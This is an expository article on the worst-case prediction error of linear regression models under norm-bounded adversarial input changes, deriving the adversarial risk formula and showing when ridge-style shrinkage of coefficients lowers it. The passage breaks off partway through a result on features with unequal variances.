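# Worst-case prediction error of linear models under adversarial input changes, and when shrinking the coefficients reduces it

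## Linear models, altered inputs and shrinkage: the background

A linear model predicts a number from a list of measurements by multiplying each measurement by a weight, or coefficient, and adding up the results. The coefficients come from past data. Statisticians have known for decades that such a model often predicts better when its coefficients are somewhat smaller than the ones that fit the past data best. They call this reduction shrinkage.

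Shrinkage may also limit the error caused by someone tampering with the measurements before they reach the model, because large coefficients can turn a small alteration into a large error. But smaller coefficients also capture less of the real signal, which can make predictions less accurate when the measurements are unaltered.

### A linear predictor and its ordinary error

*Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) used a small medical data set that later papers on adversarial attacks have reused. It contains ten measurements for each of 442 diabetes patients: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum values. The target is a score for how far the disease had progressed one year later. The first patient in the paper's table was 59, had a body mass index of 32.1 and an average blood pressure of 101, and scored 151 a year later.

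Write x for the p measurements on one patient (here p = 10), y for the score, which machine-learning papers call the label, and β for the fitted coefficients. The linear predictor is

xᵀβ = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₚβₚ.

If the coefficient on body mass index were 5, a one-unit increase in the index would raise the predicted score by 5 points, whatever the patient's other values. Most analyses first centre the data so that every measurement and the label average zero. The model then needs no constant term.

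The standard risk is the expected squared error on a fresh patient whose measurements nobody has altered:

R(β) = E[(y − xᵀβ)²].

*Ordinary Least Squares and Ridge Regression*, a tutorial from the Python library scikit-learn, fits a linear model that predicts the diabetes score from body mass index alone and tests it on 20 held-out patients. The average squared error is 2,548, so predictions are typically off by about 50 points.

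Theoretical work usually assumes that the label really is linear in the inputs apart from noise: y = xᵀβ* + ε, where β* holds the true coefficients and the noise ε has mean zero, variance σ² and no dependence on x. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, the standard risk then splits into two parts:

R(β) = σ² + (β − β*)ᵀΣ(β − β*).

No choice of coefficients removes the first part. The second is zero at β = β* and grows as the coefficients move away from β* in any direction, so shrinking the true coefficients towards zero increases the standard risk.

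### What the attacker may do

Suppose the model is finished and a new patient's record arrives. An adversary replaces x with x + Δx, and the model computes its prediction from the altered record. The adversary knows β exactly and knows y as well, but cannot change y: falsifying a blood pressure reading does nothing to the course of the disease. (A patient who really lowers her blood pressure is a different case, because y may then change along with x.) The size of Δx may not exceed a budget δ. The adversarial risk, as Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, define it, is the expected squared error when the adversary does the most damage the budget allows:

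R_adv(β) = E[ max over ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ of (y − (x + Δx)ᵀβ)² ].

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary chooses a separate change for each patient. Suppose the model predicts 160 for the patient who scored 151, and the budget lets the adversary move the prediction by up to 10 points either way. The adversary raises the prediction to 170, which increases the squared error from 81 to 361, because lowering it to 150 would reduce the squared error to 1.

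These assumptions are generous to the attacker. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, defend assuming full knowledge because it gives an upper bound on the harm. They add that attackers who don't know the coefficients can often collect similar data, fit a substitute model and use it to design their attack. Few people would have a motive to falsify these diabetes records, but the worst case is still worth computing because it also bounds the damage from any accidental input error within the budget, such as a reading from a badly calibrated scale or a mistyped entry.

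Whether the adversary should know the label is less settled. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, think it more sensible to assume that the adversary does not know it. They compare the prediction on the altered input with the noise-free value, which for a linear model is xᵀβ*. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) uses the same measure for squared error and lists several recent papers that also do. For absolute error, Peng and Yang show that the label-aware risk exceeds theirs by at most the average size of the noise, E|ε|. The two risks are therefore nearly equal when labels have little noise, but are not directly comparable when labels are noisy.

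An adversary can alter a fresh input, which leaves β unchanged, or corrupt the training data, which changes β. Biggio and Roli use the usual names for these attacks, evasion and poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote for NIST, the US standards institute, also lists the two separately. Results about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

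Random measurement errors also differ from an attack because they mostly cancel each other. Suppose every coefficient has size m and each of the p measurements has an independent error of +δ or −δ, with equal probability. The prediction then typically moves by about δm√p. An adversary who chooses each error to match the sign of its coefficient moves the prediction by δmp, which is √p times as far. This ratio is about 3 for ten measurements and 28 for a digit image of 784 pixels.

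Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found this gap in a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training it on images with random plus-or-minus noise on every pixel reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training it on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%.

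### Three ways to measure a change

A budget needs a unit of size, and the literature uses mainly three. Take two measurements and the change Δx = (0.3, −0.4).

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

With a budget of 0.5, an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit allows this change, but an ℓ1 limit does not. An ℓ∞ attack can shift every measurement by the full δ at once, so with p measurements the straight-line length of the change can reach δ√p. The same δ can therefore allow a much stronger attack under one norm than under another. The norms also suit different kinds of tampering. Biggio and Roli note that on images, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits lead to a faint blur over all the pixels, while an ℓ1 limit leads to a few heavily altered pixels that look like grains of salt and pepper.

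The same norms measure the size of β. The attack determines which one matters, because the adversary can move a prediction by at most δ times the matching "dual" norm of β.

A value of δ is hard to interpret without knowing how the measurements are scaled, since a change of one unit means something different for age than for a serum value. Efron and colleagues rescale each measurement so that its squares sum to one over the 442 patients. One standard deviation is then 1/√442, or about 0.048, so an ℓ∞ budget of δ = 0.05 lets the adversary shift all ten measurements by roughly a standard deviation each.

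### Four ways to choose the coefficients

Least squares picks the coefficients β that minimise the average squared error on the n training examples, (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)². Ridge regression minimises the same quantity plus a penalty λ‖β‖₂², and the lasso minimises it plus λ‖β‖₁. The analyst chooses λ, which controls how strongly the penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

Ridge and the lasso shrink coefficients differently. When the training measurements are uncorrelated and each has variance one, ridge divides every least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ, while the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2, stopping if it reaches zero. If least squares gives (3, 0.4) and λ = 1, ridge gives (1.5, 0.2) and the lasso gives (2.5, 0).

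Efron and colleagues fitted the lasso to the diabetes data across the full range of caps on the sum of the absolute coefficients. At a cap of 3,460, the lasso coincides with least squares. At 1,000, only body mass index, blood pressure and two of the serum values have nonzero coefficients.

When there are more features than training examples, least squares has no unique solution, because many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest norm. With a single training example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, every β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 fits exactly. The one with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (1, 2), and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 2.5), so the choice of norm again matters. Ridge regression approaches the ℓ2 solution as λ falls to zero.

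### The usual reason to shrink, and a separate one

Hoerl and Kennard introduced ridge regression in 1970. *Ridge Regularization* (2020), a review written for the method's fiftieth anniversary, explains that the ridge estimate is biased towards zero but varies less from sample to sample than the least squares estimate. This case for ridge regression does not involve adversarial changes to the inputs.

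The scikit-learn tutorial shows the effect with only two data points. It jitters their positions slightly, refits, and repeats this six times. The least-squares line changes a lot from one fit to the next, while the ridge line stays fairly steady.

A one-coefficient calculation shows why the exchange can pay. Let b be an estimate of the true coefficient β* that is right on average and has variance v, and multiply it by a factor s between 0 and 1. The expected squared error of sb is

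(1 − s)²β*² + s²v,

where the first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. The best factor is s = β*²/(β*² + v), which is always below 1. For β* = 2 and v = 1 it is 0.8, and the expected error falls from 1 to 0.8. With ten times as much data v drops to about 0.1, and the best factor rises to 0.98. With unlimited data it reaches 1, and this reason for shrinking has disappeared.

Even with enough data to know β* exactly, an adversary could still alter the inputs, and large true coefficients would magnify the alteration. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, proved that for standard Gaussian inputs and ℓ2 attacks, the best linear predictor is in general a scaled-down copy of β*, even with unlimited data. Protection against attacks is thus a separate reason to shrink the coefficients, and it can call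 for a different amount.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes cross-validation as a standard way to choose λ. The model is fitted on part of the data with different values of λ, and the value that gives the lowest error on the rest is kept. Ordinary cross-validation measures this error on unaltered inputs, so λ is chosen to address the variance problem. Any protection against attacks is a by-product of the shrinkage needed to reduce variance.

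### From spam filters to regression

The study of altered inputs began with linear models. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards, and work on malware detectors followed.

Wider attention came a decade later, when Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to an image could make deep neural networks misclassify it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as many researchers had thought. As evidence, they tested logistic regression, a linear classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error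 rate to 99%. The attack works because hundreds of small changes all push the model's weighted sum in the same direction.

That work concerned classifiers, which output a category. Exact results for regression, where the output is a number, came later. In February 2020, Javanmard and colleagues derived formulas for both the standard and the adversarial risk, and showed that lowering one can raise the other. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) still described regression as "relatively understudied".

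According to Peng and Yang, Xing and colleagues proved in 2021 that ridge regression achieves the best possible rate of convergence under ℓ2 attacks, provided that λ depends on the strength of the attack. Ribeiro and Schön later gave examples in which adding features makes a minimum-norm model more robust to ℓ2 attacks but less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. A coefficient vector can be small in one norm and large in another, so a recommendation to shrink the coefficients is incomplete unless it specifies the norm.

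With β = 0, the adversary cannot change the prediction, since Δxᵀβ = 0 for every Δx, but the model predicts the same score for every patient. With β = β*, the model has the lowest standard risk, but the adversary can shift the prediction more the larger the true coefficients are. When do coefficients smaller than β* lower the worst-case error, and by how much?

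## The formula for worst-case error

To see when smaller coefficients reduce the worst-case error, we need to write that error as an explicit function of β. For a linear model, this takes a few lines of algebra.

### The worst change to a single input

For an input x with label y, let e = y − xᵀβ be the residual, which is the error before the attack. If the adversary changes the input to x + Δx, the prediction changes by t = Δxᵀβ and the squared error becomes (e − t)². The choice of Δx therefore affects the error only through the single number t, however many features there are.

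In an ℓ∞ attack no feature changes by more than δ, so

|t| ≤ |Δx₁||β₁| + … + |Δxₚ||βₚ| ≤ δ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|) = δ‖β‖₁.

In an ℓ1 attack the absolute changes add up to at most δ, so the same sum is at most δ times the largest absolute coefficient, δ‖β‖∞. For an ℓ2 attack the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |t| ≤ δ‖β‖₂. All three bounds are cases of Hölder's inequality, which bounds |Δxᵀβ| by the ℓq norm of Δx times the ℓr norm of β whenever 1/q + 1/r = 1 (with 1/∞ = 0). The ℓr norm is the dual of the ℓq norm. From here on, ‖β‖ without a subscript means the dual norm for the attack under discussion.

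So t lies between −δ‖β‖ and δ‖β‖. As a function of t, (e − t)² is a parabola with its lowest point at t = e, and its largest value on this interval is at the end farther from e. That end is −δ‖β‖ when e is positive and +δ‖β‖ when e is negative. Either way, the squared error there is

(|y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖)².

This is the worst case only if some permitted change actually moves the prediction that far. Let s be +1 if e is positive and −1 if it is negative (if e = 0, either will do). The following changes all give Δxᵀβ = −sδ‖β‖:

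- For an ℓ2 attack, Δx = −sδβ/‖β‖₂, so each feature changes in proportion to its coefficient.
- For an ℓ∞ attack, Δxᵢ = −sδ·sign(βᵢ), so every feature changes by the full δ.
- For an ℓ1 attack, the whole budget goes to the feature j whose coefficient is largest in absolute value: Δxⱼ = −sδ·sign(βⱼ), and nothing else changes.

Ribeiro and Schön prove the formula this way. They omit the absolute value and the sign from the ℓ1 change, so their version works only when the coefficient with the largest absolute value is positive. Scetbon and Dohmatob, in *Robust Linear Regression*, give a different proof that covers any norm.

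Suppose β = (3, 4), e = 1 and δ = 0.1. The squared error before the attack is 1. The label is above the prediction, so the adversary lowers the prediction.

| Attack | Worst change Δx | Dual norm of β | Change in prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 5 | −0.5 | 1.5² = 2.25 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, −0.1) | 7 | −0.7 | 1.7² = 2.89 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1) | 4 | −0.4 | 1.4² = 1.96 |

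In the diabetes data, the absolute values of the least-squares coefficients add up to 3,460. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of δ = 0.05, roughly one standard deviation per measurement, can therefore move a patient's predicted score by δ‖β‖ = 173 points. For the lasso fit, which caps that sum at 1,000, the same budget moves the score by 50 points.

The same argument works if the budget differs between features. If the adversary can change feature i by at most δᵢ, the prediction moves by at most δ₁|β₁| + … + δₚ|βₚ|. A feature that the adversary cannot change has δᵢ = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum.

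Coefficients can also become smaller without any gain in protection. Expressing a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 100 but makes the same physical change numerically 100 times as large, so δ‖β‖ stays the same. Ribeiro and Schön prove this for rescaling all the inputs by the same factor. Shrinking the coefficients protects only if the units and the permitted changes stay fixed.

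### The average over inputs

Expanding the square and averaging over fresh inputs gives the adversarial risk:

R_adv(β) = R(β) + 2δ‖β‖·E|y − xᵀβ| + δ²‖β‖².

The first term is the standard risk. The second, the cross term, arises because the adversary always pushes the prediction in the direction of the existing error. The third is the squared change in the prediction, which would be the whole error if the model had been exactly right before the attack. For example, a push of 0.5 on top of an error of 1 raises the squared error by 1.25, of which 1 comes from the cross term and 0.25 from the squared change.

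For small budgets, the cross term is much larger than the last term because it is proportional to δ rather than δ². The cross term also makes an attack more damaging to an inaccurate model than to an accurate one with the same coefficients.

When the inputs and the label noise are Gaussian with mean zero, the residual is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance R. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is

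2∫₀^∞ z·exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = √(2/π) = c ≈ 0.798,

so E|y − xᵀβ| = c√R, and the risk becomes

R_adv(β) = R + 2cδ‖β‖√R + δ²‖β‖².

Javanmard and colleagues derived this formula for ℓ2 attacks on uncorrelated inputs. Dohmatob and Scetbon state it for every attack norm and every input covariance Σ in a later paper, also titled *Robust Linear Regression*.

Suppose the model has the true coefficients, β = β* = (3, 4), and the noise variance is σ² = 1. Then R = 1, and an ℓ2 attack with δ = 0.1 raises the risk to 1 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 2.05. With σ = 3 and the same coefficients, R is 9 and the same attack adds 2.64 rather than 1.05. The attack adds more because the model's errors are already larger, so label noise increases the added risk from large coefficients even when those coefficients are correct.

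### The risk is convex in the coefficients

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

Ribeiro and Schön prove that the adversarial risk is convex in β. The absolute residual |y − xᵀβ| is convex because it is the absolute value of a linear function, and the norm ‖β‖ is convex by the triangle inequality. The sum |y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖, with δ ≥ 0, is therefore convex and never negative. Squaring such a function preserves convexity, as does averaging the result over inputs. The proof uses no Gaussian assumption and works for every attack norm. It also applies to an average over training data, so standard convex-optimisation software can carry out adversarial training for linear regression.

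Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, prove a slightly stronger result for Gaussian inputs and ℓ2 attacks when prediction error is measured against the noise-free signal. This risk curves upwards in every direction at every β except 0 and β*, where it may have a kink, so it has exactly one minimiser.

Scetbon and Dohmatob, on the other hand, call the same kind of risk non-convex. That appears to be a mistake, perhaps an understandable one, because the cross term really is non-convex on its own. Take a single feature of variance one with β* = 1 and no label noise. For β between 0 and 1, the cross term 2cδβ(1 − β) curves downwards. But the full risk,

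(1 − β)² + 2cδβ(1 − β) + δ²β²,

has second derivative 2 − 4cδ + 2δ². This is smallest at δ = c, where it is about 0.73, so the other two terms always outweigh the downward curve.

### A bound without the cross term

The cross term is awkward because it depends on the average absolute error, which statisticians report less often than the average squared error. Ribeiro and Schön show how much is lost by leaving it out:

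R + δ²‖β‖² ≤ R_adv(β) ≤ 2(R + δ²‖β‖²).

The lower bound holds because the cross term is never negative. For the upper bound, the average absolute error is at most √R (Jensen's inequality), so R_adv is at most (√R + δ‖β‖)². Since 2uv ≤ u² + v² for any two numbers, that square is at most 2(R + δ²‖β‖²).

The simple sum R + δ²‖β‖² is the expected squared error when an adversary makes the largest possible push but tosses a coin to decide its direction, because the average of (e + δ‖β‖)² and (e − δ‖β‖)² is e² + δ²‖β‖². An adversary who knows which way the model is already wrong can therefore at most double this risk. The factor is close to 2 only if all errors have about the same size and δ‖β‖ is close to that size. With Gaussian errors, the factor is at most 1 + c, or about 1.8, and it approaches 1 when either R or δ²‖β‖² is much larger than the other.

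For ℓ2 attacks, the sum is the standard risk plus a ridge penalty of weight δ². A model that minimises it has at most twice the lowest achievable adversarial risk. Its coefficients may still differ noticeably from the best ones, so the bound is better for judging orders of magnitude than for choosing the exact amount of shrinkage. Dohmatob and Scetbon use it this way in an example with a sparse β*, where they write the risk of the true coefficients as σ² + δ²‖β*‖². In the Gaussian example above, this would give 1.25 instead of 2.05.

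The expression (√R + δ‖β‖)² is itself a closer approximation. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that, for Gaussian errors, it is between 1 and 2/(1 + c) ≈ 1.1124 times the true risk. In the example it gives 2.25.

### Random noise of the same length

Now replace the adversary with chance: Δx has ℓ2 length δ, as before, but points in a uniformly random direction. A random direction is as likely to reduce the error as to increase it, so the cross term averages to zero. The squared length δ² also spreads evenly over the p dimensions, and only the share along β affects the prediction. The expected squared error on one input is

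e² + δ²‖β‖₂²/p.

With 784 features, e = 1 and δ‖β‖₂ = 0.5, the noise adds about 0.0003 to the squared error. The ℓ2 adversary adds 1.25, about 3,900 times as much.

If the input moves along a random line and the adversary chooses only whether it moves forwards or backwards, the cross term returns. The average increase then rises to about 0.029, roughly 90 times the increase from pure noise.

Research on linear classifiers has found the same gap between random and adversarial changes. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be about √p times as long as the smallest adversarial change before it is likely to alter the classifier's decision. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the intermediate cases, where the adversary can choose any change within a random k-dimensional subspace. The change must then be about √(p/k) times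 as long as the smallest unrestricted one. In regression, such an adversary can change the prediction by about √(k/p) of the full δ‖β‖₂, so one limited to a random 1% of the dimensions can still produce about a tenth of the full change.

A model can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still be easy to attack. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows how to convert a linear classifier's error rate under noise into the length of the adversarial change needed to cause an error. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on every feature causes an error 1% of the time, an adversarial change of length 0.23 is enough. Only the noise component perpendicular to the decision boundary affects the classification. That component has standard deviation 0.1 regardless of the number of features, so it exceeds 0.23, or 2.3 standard deviations, about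 1% of the time. With 784 features, the full noise vector typically has length 2.8, twelve times that of the adversarial change.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports a similar pattern in image experiments. Random changes altered the label only after many attempts, and only when they were much larger than the smallest adversarial change.

The number of features also affects whether an attack looks small. Dohmatob and Scetbon call an attack "genuinely small" if δ is far below the typical length of an input, which is about √p for uncorrelated features of variance one. With 10,000 such features, a change of length 1 is about 1% of the input's length. But it can move the prediction xᵀβ by ‖β‖₂, which is one standard deviation of the predictions.

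### An attacker who knows less

The formula assumes that the adversary knows both the label and the coefficients. Suppose first that the adversary knows the noise-free signal xᵀβ* but not the label noise ε. The noise then averages out of the cross term, and in the Gaussian case the expected error is

R + 2cδ‖β‖√(R − σ²) + δ²‖β‖².

This is the risk that Xing and colleagues study, plus σ². For a model with the true coefficients, R equals σ² and the cross term disappears. In the earlier example, the risk is then 1.25 rather than 2.05.

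Shrinkage gives the adversary some of this missing information. If β is β* multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, every prediction is closer to zero than the noise-free signal. The adversary can then tell which way the model is wrong from the sign of the prediction, without knowing the label, and pushes the prediction towards zero and past it.

An attacker who doesn't know β can design the attack on a substitute model with coefficients b. In an ℓ2 attack, the prediction moves by δ‖β‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between b and β. With b = (4, 3) in place of the true (3, 4), the cosine is 0.96 and the squared error in the worked case falls only from 2.25 to 2.19. An ℓ∞ attack requires only the signs of the coefficients, which are the same in both models, so the squared error stays at 2.89. An ℓ1 attack depends on identifying the largest coefficient. The substitute's largest coefficient is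 on the wrong feature, so the squared error falls from 1.96 to 1.69.

None of these attacks depends on the overall size of b, so shrinking all the coefficients by a common factor does not hide them. An attacker who can submit inputs and see the predictions can learn every coefficient in p + 1 queries by submitting a baseline input and then raising one feature at a time by one unit. Attacks designed on substitute models also work outside linear regression. *INTARG* (2026), a paper on attacking time-series forecasts, cites an earlier finding by Fawaz and colleagues that such attacks carry over from one time-series classifier to another.

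### Other inputs and other models

The formula for a single input, the convexity proof and the factor-of-two bound do not depend on how the inputs are distributed. If the errors are not Gaussian, only the constant c changes. It becomes the ratio of the average absolute error to √R, which depends on the shape of the error distribution. The table shows the adversarial risk for R = 1 and δ‖β‖ = 0.5.

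| Distribution of the errors | Ratio | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Uniform | 0.87 | 2.12 |
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 0.71 | 1.96 |
| Zero in 99% of cases, ±10 in the rest | 0.10 | 1.35 |

If a few large errors account for most of R, the typical error is small and the adversary can increase the risk less. The ratio can also change with β, because the shape of the error distribution depends on the coefficients. When it does, R and ‖β‖ alone do not determine the adversarial risk.

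Limits on valid inputs can also weaken the attack. For example, a pixel that is already black cannot become darker. The definition in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* requires the altered input to stay within the permitted domain, and Peng and Yang allow a different set of changes for each input. Under such limits, (|e| + δ‖β‖)² is still an upper bound for a linear model, but the adversary may not be able to reach it.

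Nonlinear models lose more of the result. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of a prediction function f, the smallest number for which f(x) never changes by more than L times the size of the change in x. Ribeiro and Schön show that

R_adv(f) ≤ E[(|y − f(x)| + δL)²].

For a linear model, L = ‖β‖ and the two sides are equal, because the slope is the same everywhere. A nonlinear function may reach its steepest slope only in places that few inputs come near. Suppose f rises from 0 to 1 as a single input goes from 0 to 0.01, and is flat everywhere else. Then L = 100, and for a residual of 1 and δ = 0.1 the bound is (1 + 10)² = 121. No attack can move the prediction by more than 1, so the worst case is at most (1 + 1)² = 4. A model with a large Lipschitz constant is therefore not necessarily vulnerable, although a small constant still guarantees that an attack can do only limited damage.

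## How much shrinkage is best at each attack strength

Suppose the analyst knows β*, Σ and σ² exactly and expects an ℓ2 attack. Nothing remains to estimate, so shrinkage can lower the worst-case risk only because of the attack. The best amount of shrinkage is different for other attack norms and when the coefficients must be learned from limited data. Until the general rule at the end, ‖·‖ means the ℓ2 norm.

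### One factor for all the coefficients

Start with uncorrelated Gaussian features of variance one, so that Σ = I. The standard risk depends only on the distance between β and β*, and the damage from the attack depends on that risk and on the length of β. Among all coefficient vectors of a given length, the closest to β* is the one that points in the same direction. The best coefficients therefore have the form β = sβ* with s between 0 and 1, and the problem reduces to choosing one number:

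R_adv(s) = R + 2cδs‖β*‖√R + δ²s²‖β*‖², where R = σ² + (1 − s)²‖β*‖².

When ‖β*‖ = σ = 1 and the attack is weak (δ = 0.1), shrinking the coefficients by 1% raises the standard risk by 0.0001 and lowers the two attack terms by 0.0018. Shrinking them by 10% raises the standard risk by 0.010 and lowers the attack terms by 0.017. At 20%, the standard risk rises by 0.040 and the attack terms fall by only 0.033, so the total risk is higher than with no shrinkage.

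The first small reduction is such a good bargain because R is at its minimum when s = 1, and a curve is flat at its minimum. A reduction of u = 1 − s raises R by u²‖β*‖², which is second order in u. The attack terms have no minimum there. They fall by about

2u(cδσ‖β*‖ + δ²‖β*‖²),

which is first order. However small δ is, a small enough u costs less than it saves, so with noisy labels any attack at all calls for some shrinkage. For weak attacks, balancing the cost against the larger part of the saving gives a best reduction of about cδσ/‖β*‖, or 8% in the example.

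The gain from such a small reduction is also small. At δ = 0.1 the best factor is 0.92, and it lowers the adversarial risk only from 1.170 to 1.162. At δ = 0.5 shrinkage matters more:

| Coefficients | s | Standard risk | Cross term | Squared change | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.05 |
| Best | 0.52 | 1.23 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 1.76 |
| Zero | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

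The true coefficients do slightly worse here than a model that always predicts zero. Roughly halving them adds 0.23 to the standard risk and removes 0.52 from the attack terms, mostly from the cross term. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of features, so halving the coefficients is about right even with thousands of features, where a change of length 0.5 is tiny compared with a typical input.

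Javanmard and colleagues use the same case, with signal and noise of equal size and δ = 0.5, to plot the trade-off between the two risks. They also give an equation for the best factor. Written as s = 1/(1 + λ), it satisfies

λ = (δ² + cδA)/(1 + cδ/A), where A = √R/‖β‖.

Both R and β depend on λ, so the equation must be solved numerically. For δ = 0.5, the solution is λ ≈ 0.93, which corresponds to the factor of 0.52 in the table. Ridge regression with penalty λ shrinks these coefficients by the same factor.

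### When predicting zero is best

The best shrinkage factor falls to exactly zero at a finite attack strength δ. The proof by Javanmard and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it sets the gradient of the risk to zero, and the gradient is undefined at β = 0, where the risk has a kink. Comparing two slopes gives the threshold.

Start from s = 0 and raise s slightly. The standard risk falls by about 2s‖β*‖², since the model begins to capture some signal. The cross term rises by about 2cδs‖β*‖√(‖β*‖² + σ²), and the squared change is negligible. The second amount is at least as large as the first once

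δ ≥ ‖β*‖/(c√(‖β*‖² + σ²)).

Because the risk is convex, if no small move away from zero coefficients reduces it, no larger move will either. For ‖β*‖ = σ = 1, the threshold attack strength is 0.89.

The square of the fraction in this threshold, ‖β*‖²/(‖β*‖² + σ²), is the share of the label's variance that the true signal explains. The smaller this share, the lower the attack strength at which zero becomes the best prediction. The threshold is δ = 0.89 if the signal explains half the variance, 0.63 if it explains a quarter, and 0.40 if it explains a tenth.

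Below the threshold, the best amount of shrinkage also increases with noise. At δ = 0.5, the best factor is 0.93 when σ is a tenth of ‖β*‖, 0.73 when it is half, 0.52 when the two are equal and 0.12 when σ is twice ‖β*‖. Once σ exceeds about 2.3 times ‖β*‖, the best factor is zero. The best factor falls because noise enlarges the cross term; β* is known, so estimation error plays no part.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) prove in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* that minimising the worst-case error on training data also sets every coefficient to zero when the budget is large.

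### Without label noise, weak attacks call for no shrinkage

Xing and colleagues measure the error against the noise-free signal xᵀβ*, which suits labels without noise or an adversary who doesn't know the noise. For uncorrelated features of variance one, their risk is

‖β*‖²[(1 − s)² + 2cδs(1 − s) + δ²s²].

The true coefficients now make no error before the attack, so the cross term is zero at s = 1. Shrinking them by a small fraction u introduces an error that the adversary can enlarge. Relative to ‖β*‖², the cross term rises by about 2cδu, while the squared change falls by about 2δ²u. Both are first order in u, so shrinkage reduces the worst-case error only if δ exceeds c ≈ 0.80.

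Above that strength, setting the derivative to zero gives the formula of Xing and colleagues:

s = (1 − cδ)/(1 − 2cδ + δ²).

The best s falls from 1 at δ = c to 0 at δ = 1/c ≈ 1.25. At δ = 1, the true coefficients and the zero model both have a risk of ‖β*‖², and the best s is 0.5, which lowers the risk to 0.90‖β*‖². The following table compares the two cases.

| δ | Best s, σ = ‖β*‖ | Best s, no noise |
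|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1.30 | 0 | 0 |

At δ = 0.75, it is best to shrink the coefficients by four fifths in the noisy case and to leave them unchanged in the noise-free case. Xing and colleagues also define the label-based risk and remark that its properties are similar when the noise is Gaussian. This is true of convexity, but not of the lower threshold, which disappears.

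The threshold disappears with noise because a small amount of shrinkage then adds little to the existing error. Suppose ‖β*‖ = 1 and the coefficients shrink by 10%. Without noise, the root-mean-square error before the attack rises from 0 to 0.1. With σ = 1, it rises only from 1 to √1.01, or about 1.005. Shrinkage therefore gives the adversary almost no additional error to increase, while the smaller coefficients reduce the effect of every input change. In the equation for λ, the ratio A approaches σ/‖β*‖ as β approaches β*. With noise, this limit is positive, so λ stays positive too, whereas without noise both A and λ can fall to zero.

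The transition is gradual for Gaussian noise. With σ at a tenth of ‖β*‖, the best factor is still above 0.9 at δ = 0.5, close to the noise-free answer. For other kinds of noise, the best factor depends on more than the variance. Suppose ‖β*‖ = 1 and the noise is zero in 99% of cases and ±10 in the rest, which gives a variance of 1. Without an attack, the true coefficients then predict exactly in almost all cases, and the lower threshold is about 0.69 by a similar first-order calculation.

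Under the noise-free measure, linear models with features like these need no shrinkage against attacks with δ below 0.80. But an analyst who expects an adversary to know the label, or who wants a guarantee against every change within the budget, should start shrinking the coefficients at much lower attack strengths.

### Features with unequal variances

A common factor is best only because all the features have the same variance. Now let Σ be any covariance matrix with no zero-variance direction. Setting the gradient of the adversarial risk to zero gives

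(1 + cδ/A)Σ(β − β*) + (δ² + cδA)β = 0,

with A = √R/‖β‖ as before. Dividing by the first bracket leaves Σ(β* − β) = λβ, where λ is again (δ² + cδA)/(1 + cδ/A). Solving for β gives

β = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ*.

These are the coefficients that ridge regression with penalty λ would find with unlimited data. If the features are uncorrelated, ridge multiplies the coefficient of a feature with variance v by v/(v + λ), so it shrinks the coefficients of low-variance features the most. These features warrant more shrinkage because an ℓ2 adversary can move any feature by the same amount, whatever its variance. A coefficient of 1 on a low-variance feature lets the adversary change the prediction as much as a coefficient of 1 on a high-variance feature, but contributes less to the prediction. For correlated features, the same factors apply along the principal directions of Σ.

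Proposition 1 of Xing and colleagues states this result for the noise-free target, for which A = √((β − β*)ᵀΣ(β − β*))/‖β‖. They prove that the best coefficients always have the ridge form, with three cases separated by two thresholds:

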